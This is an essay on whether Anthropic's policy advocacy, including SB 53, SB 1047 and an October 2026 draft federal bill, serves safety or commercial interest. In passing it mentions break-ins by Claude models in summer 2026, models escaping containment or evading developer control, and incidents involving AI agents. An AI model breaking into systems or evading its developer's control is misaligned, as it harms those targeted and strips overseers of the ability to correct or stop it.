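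Anthropic's June 2026 framework could apply to a young company sooner, because it would cover a laboratory that spent enough on research even if the laboratory had nothing to sell yet. Anthropic has most reason to fear this kind of newcomer, but such a company can also afford lawyers.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The nearest official figure is for a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required frontier developers to report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the department's estimate as 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California used for lawyers, that comes to roughly $34,000 a year for each company.

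Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and one technology executive guessed between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three language models to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, with Claude's the highest. None of these numbers is reliable, but even the executive's upper figure is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

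These estimates cover reporting and leave out most of the cost of testing. Anthropic's biology exercises with teams of PhD-level scientists must cost far more than the paperwork. SB 53 does not require rivals to run similar exercises, since each company chooses its own tests. The June framework would add an independent evaluator's fee. This is the kind of fixed cost the critics describe, but only companies above the thresholds would have to pay it.

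Fixed costs matter more under broader laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The act also applies to many smaller companies, for which such costs could be decisive.

Other policies Anthropic supports would do more than the system card rules to hold back competitors, so they are better evidence for the suspicion that it uses the law against its rivals. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) backed tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic gives national security as its reason, and Amodei says the company has given up substantial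 revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

### Duties Anthropic had already taken on

The critics have a stronger case when they say that Anthropic asks for laws it already obeys. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as a transparency report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Anthropic's cards contained most of the required information before the law existed. The law added reports to the state and the threat of penalties, but these are modest changes for a company that was already testing its models and writing up the results.

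Anthropic has repeated this sequence with stricter measures. It shared its risk report with METR, then proposed that every large developer hire an outside evaluator. It committed to hosting evaluators in September 2026, and Amodei asked for a law on them in November. Karpf sees this as a company asking the government to impose its own practices on everyone else. But a company that sincerely believed a safeguard was necessary would probably also adopt it, find that doing so alone was a disadvantage, and ask for a law that bound its rivals too. A company that wanted only to raise its rivals' costs would take the same steps in the same order, so Anthropic's motive cannot be inferred from them.

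Support for rules that restrict Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence. A power to block dangerous models comes closest to such a rule, because it would affect the leading company first, and Anthropic has often been in the lead. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it favors could "slow our growth relative to competitors". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes this warning and another, that regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent rivals. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the first warning is weak evidence that Anthropic is accepting a disadvantage. The second is stronger evidence because it describes something Anthropic says has already happened.

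### Political costs and political spending

The filing also mentions the risk of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which Stanciuc (2026) highlights in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic has had trouble with the government. Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for 18 days, according to the Economic Security Project, and lifted the controls after the company agreed to work with the government on safety protocols.

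It is hard to say how much of this hostility came from Anthropic's lobbying for transparency. The Council on Foreign Relations traces a separate clash with the Pentagon to the limits Anthropic set on military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Relations have not been uniformly bad, since Amodei dined privately with Trump in September. The hostility also did not visibly hurt sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion the following August.

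Anthropic has spent heavily on politics. It spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and in July it gave another $20 million. Anthropic says that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) links the group to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. A large gift for public education leaves a group freer to spend its other money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the three super PACs in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and that money can be used to support or oppose candidates.

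Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had therefore supplied up to a quarter of its funds before the second gift. Technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation back the main opposing group, Leading the Future. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

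Even the high estimates put the cost of reporting below $1 million a year for each company, so $40 million would be a strange amount for Anthropic to spend if its only aim were to burden rivals with disclosure rules. The money makes more sense as support for the whole program, including the power to block models and the controls on chips. Those measures could affect competition far more than system cards do, and they are also the ones Anthropic says matter most for safety.

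## The charge that Anthropic asks for too little

Many AI safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint from Sacks's. They say Anthropic supports rules it can easily accept and helps weaken stricter ones. They point mainly to its role in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 and to the federal bill it circulated in Congress in autumn 2026.

### The SB 1047 letters

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The July 2024 version would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone had been harmed.

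That month Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, with a company's liability depending partly on the quality of its safety plan. It also asked legislators to remove the new agency and the requirement that cloud companies check who their largest customers were, and to narrow the whistleblower protections. It argued mainly that AI safety was too young a field for a state to know which precautions worked.

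Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the agency and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred only if there was an imminent threat to public safety. They kept the customer checks and the whistleblower protections. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

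In early December 2026, Amodei replied on X to a critic who had accused Anthropic of saying one thing and lobbying for another. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, carries his post in full in translation. By his account, the company concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and all of them detested the bill. Amodei says he spent weeks on it, wrote several alternative versions himself and tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks this nearly succeeded. After sending the letter, he phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's support. He also blames safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill, which he believes helped create the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years.

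The veto supports part of this account, since Newsom would hardly have signed the original bill if he would not sign the weaker one. But the concessions did not produce a law, and they removed the kind of enforcement that Anthropic requested two years later.

Amodei defends the endorsement of SB 53 in the same way. He writes that Anthropic had drafted a stronger text, which the bill's authors used as one of their sources, and that they then had to compromise to get another large AI company to take a neutral position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, fits his view of what was possible. It finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Advocates of stricter laws could cite the same finding, since laws that mirror industry practice require little of a company like Anthropic.

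A more serious allegation is that in December 2024 Jack Clark pressed Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, for federal preemption of state AI laws. It comes from an online critic of Anthropic who relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has publicly confirmed it. One reader objected that Obernolte may already have been planning preemption and that Clark may only have been discussing those plans with him. If true, the allegation would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that since 2024 it has accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

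Anthropic's later conduct suggests otherwise. In 2025 it opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. Republicans then tried to preempt state laws through the annual defense bill, as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* mentions. Amodei says Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting each such effort. He also says the company played a key role in passing an Illinois law that he calls the country's strongest on AI safety.

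### The October 2026 draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. The company's representatives had pitched it quietly, according to three people whose accounts Reuters summarizes in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic describes the draft as a translation of its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework into legislative language, but several of the draft's terms are weaker than the framework's.

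The clearest difference is over state law. In June, Anthropic had demanded strong federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without such rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that it would have displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic had just helped to pass the Illinois law. The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally gives them 15 days. The draft would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

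The draft also dropped the June idea of having government agencies rate and assign independent evaluators. Instead, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would give the department no power to respond by setting standards for evaluators later.

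The government's power to block a model also shrank, since it could no longer block one because the developer had failed to publish its documents. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

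These figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. California uses them to decide which risks a company must assess and report, and a company can write about a risk that is remote or poorly understood. By contrast, the draft would require the government to show that harm on this scale was imminent before it could stop a model. The government may not have that evidence until it is too late to act. The break-ins by Claude models that came to light over the summer of 2026 would have fallen far short of this threshold.

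Commerce would also need an order from a federal court. According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. This undercuts the framework, in which an evaluator's finding of significant risk could itself be grounds for action. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

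Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make an order against a frontier model harder to obtain than under existing law, because it also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Preemption would also have affected system cards, though critics paid less attention to them. If Congress overrode SB 53 and adopted the looser rule in Anthropic's June text, companies would not have to publish a card before selling a new model that was no more dangerous and no less protected than its predecessors, and states could not require one.

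### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the subject. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The 269-page draft covered much besides frontier models, including disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

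FRONTIER would also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the three state laws would fare much the same under either bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June discussion draft would preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Even so, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption. Anthropic was therefore not alone in offering to trade away the state laws, but its critics complain that it asked for less in return.

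FRONTIER sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, which Anthropic's draft lacked, and Hashim considers it much stronger on blocking dangerous models. FRONTIER also drops the draft's ban on state courts and legislatures suspending a model. Hashim's other major objection is that Anthropic's draft was rigid. Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year, so a law that only Congress can update looks poorly suited to Anthropic's own forecasts.

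Hashim does find the draft better than FRONTIER in some areas. It had good provisions on developers' security, and ways of dealing with models that escape containment and with the risks of automated AI research. This counts against the idea that Anthropic simply removed whatever would bind it, since automated research is a large and growing part of Anthropic's own work and the subject on which outsiders most dispute its system cards.

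### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices that wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz answers that people read a draft bill as what its sponsor is asking for, so a weak one lowers everyone's expectations.

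Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft already protected state whistleblower laws and liability under state common law. But he acknowledged that the language was not precise enough, and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The concession was partial, since he still wanted common federal rules for publishing test results and reporting incidents, which are the core of SB 53.

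He defended the court procedure, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, and that judges should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never use the power. He compared the procedure to the emergency procedures for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, and that even workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

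Cimino noted that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz accepts that they began as a compromise, but thinks recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, have strengthened the case for lowering them. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested future policy proposals would deal with some of the remaining problems.

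Amodei went further in his December post, writing that the preemption language was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill. He took responsibility for both mistakes and admitted that he had not read the draft. He explained that it was a quick attempt to meet requests from Congress, and that he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, if Anthropic had been making a serious push to pass a bill. He promised that Anthropic would judge future bills by the five principles he set out in November, with federal law mainly a floor.

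He kept his position on the courts, arguing that officials with unlimited power to block models may approve them too easily because nobody makes them justify their decisions, while an agency that must explain its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible, but he gave no example, and the argument supports only judicial review. It does not justify having a judge give no weight to the evaluator's findings, or mentioning in the draft the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

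### Explanations for the weak draft

The obvious explanation is commercial interest, since self-certified evaluators, a high bar for blocking and a single set of disclosure rules would all help a company that sells frontier models. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had criticized an OpenAI proposal for specifying preemption far more fully than the institutions that would assess the models. Anthropic's draft had a similar imbalance, which suggests that the two companies' shared position in the market influenced both texts. But a company that cared only about cost would hardly have volunteered for outside evaluation and new rules on automated research. Amodei says nobody had pressed Anthropic to propose the June framework.

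Hashim and Mowshowitz both put more weight on fear of the government. Mowshowitz calls the Commerce Department's suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 a terrible, ad hoc use of power that damaged relations with American allies. A company that had been through such a suspension would want a judge involved before another official could suspend its models, and the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model.

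That clause is the best evidence for this explanation, but Anthropic had already listed court approval as an option in the framework it published that same month, so the idea may be older than the order. And Cimino said that the blocking power would not replace the government's authority over national security or export controls. If he is right, the draft would not have prevented a repeat of the June order. Fear of federal officials also does little to explain why evaluators could certify themselves.

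Cimino's reply suggests that compromise was another motive. He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was also skeptical of strict requirements. These pressures could account for the preemption clause, but they explain the rest poorly, because members of both parties had already backed a bill with stricter rules for evaluators. By October, the politics had also moved toward regulation after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law, since there would then be little reason to make concessions to win votes.

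The best explanation for the preemption clause is poor internal control. Amodei, the chief executive, had not read the clause, which contradicted a policy Anthropic had published four months earlier, and the company disowned it within days. He was also publicly calling for a slowdown in September, at about the time his staff were circulating a text that didn't include one. He says the policy team was still working out how to turn those newer ideas into law.

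Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the other weak provisions. Cimino defended the court procedure as a deliberate balance, and Amodei defended the principle behind it again in December, after seven weeks of criticism. Anthropic seems to have wanted that procedure, and its experience in June gave it both a commercial and a principled reason to do so. The self-certified evaluators are harder to excuse, because Anthropic had identified the danger of lenient evaluators in June and proposed a remedy, but left it out of the draft.
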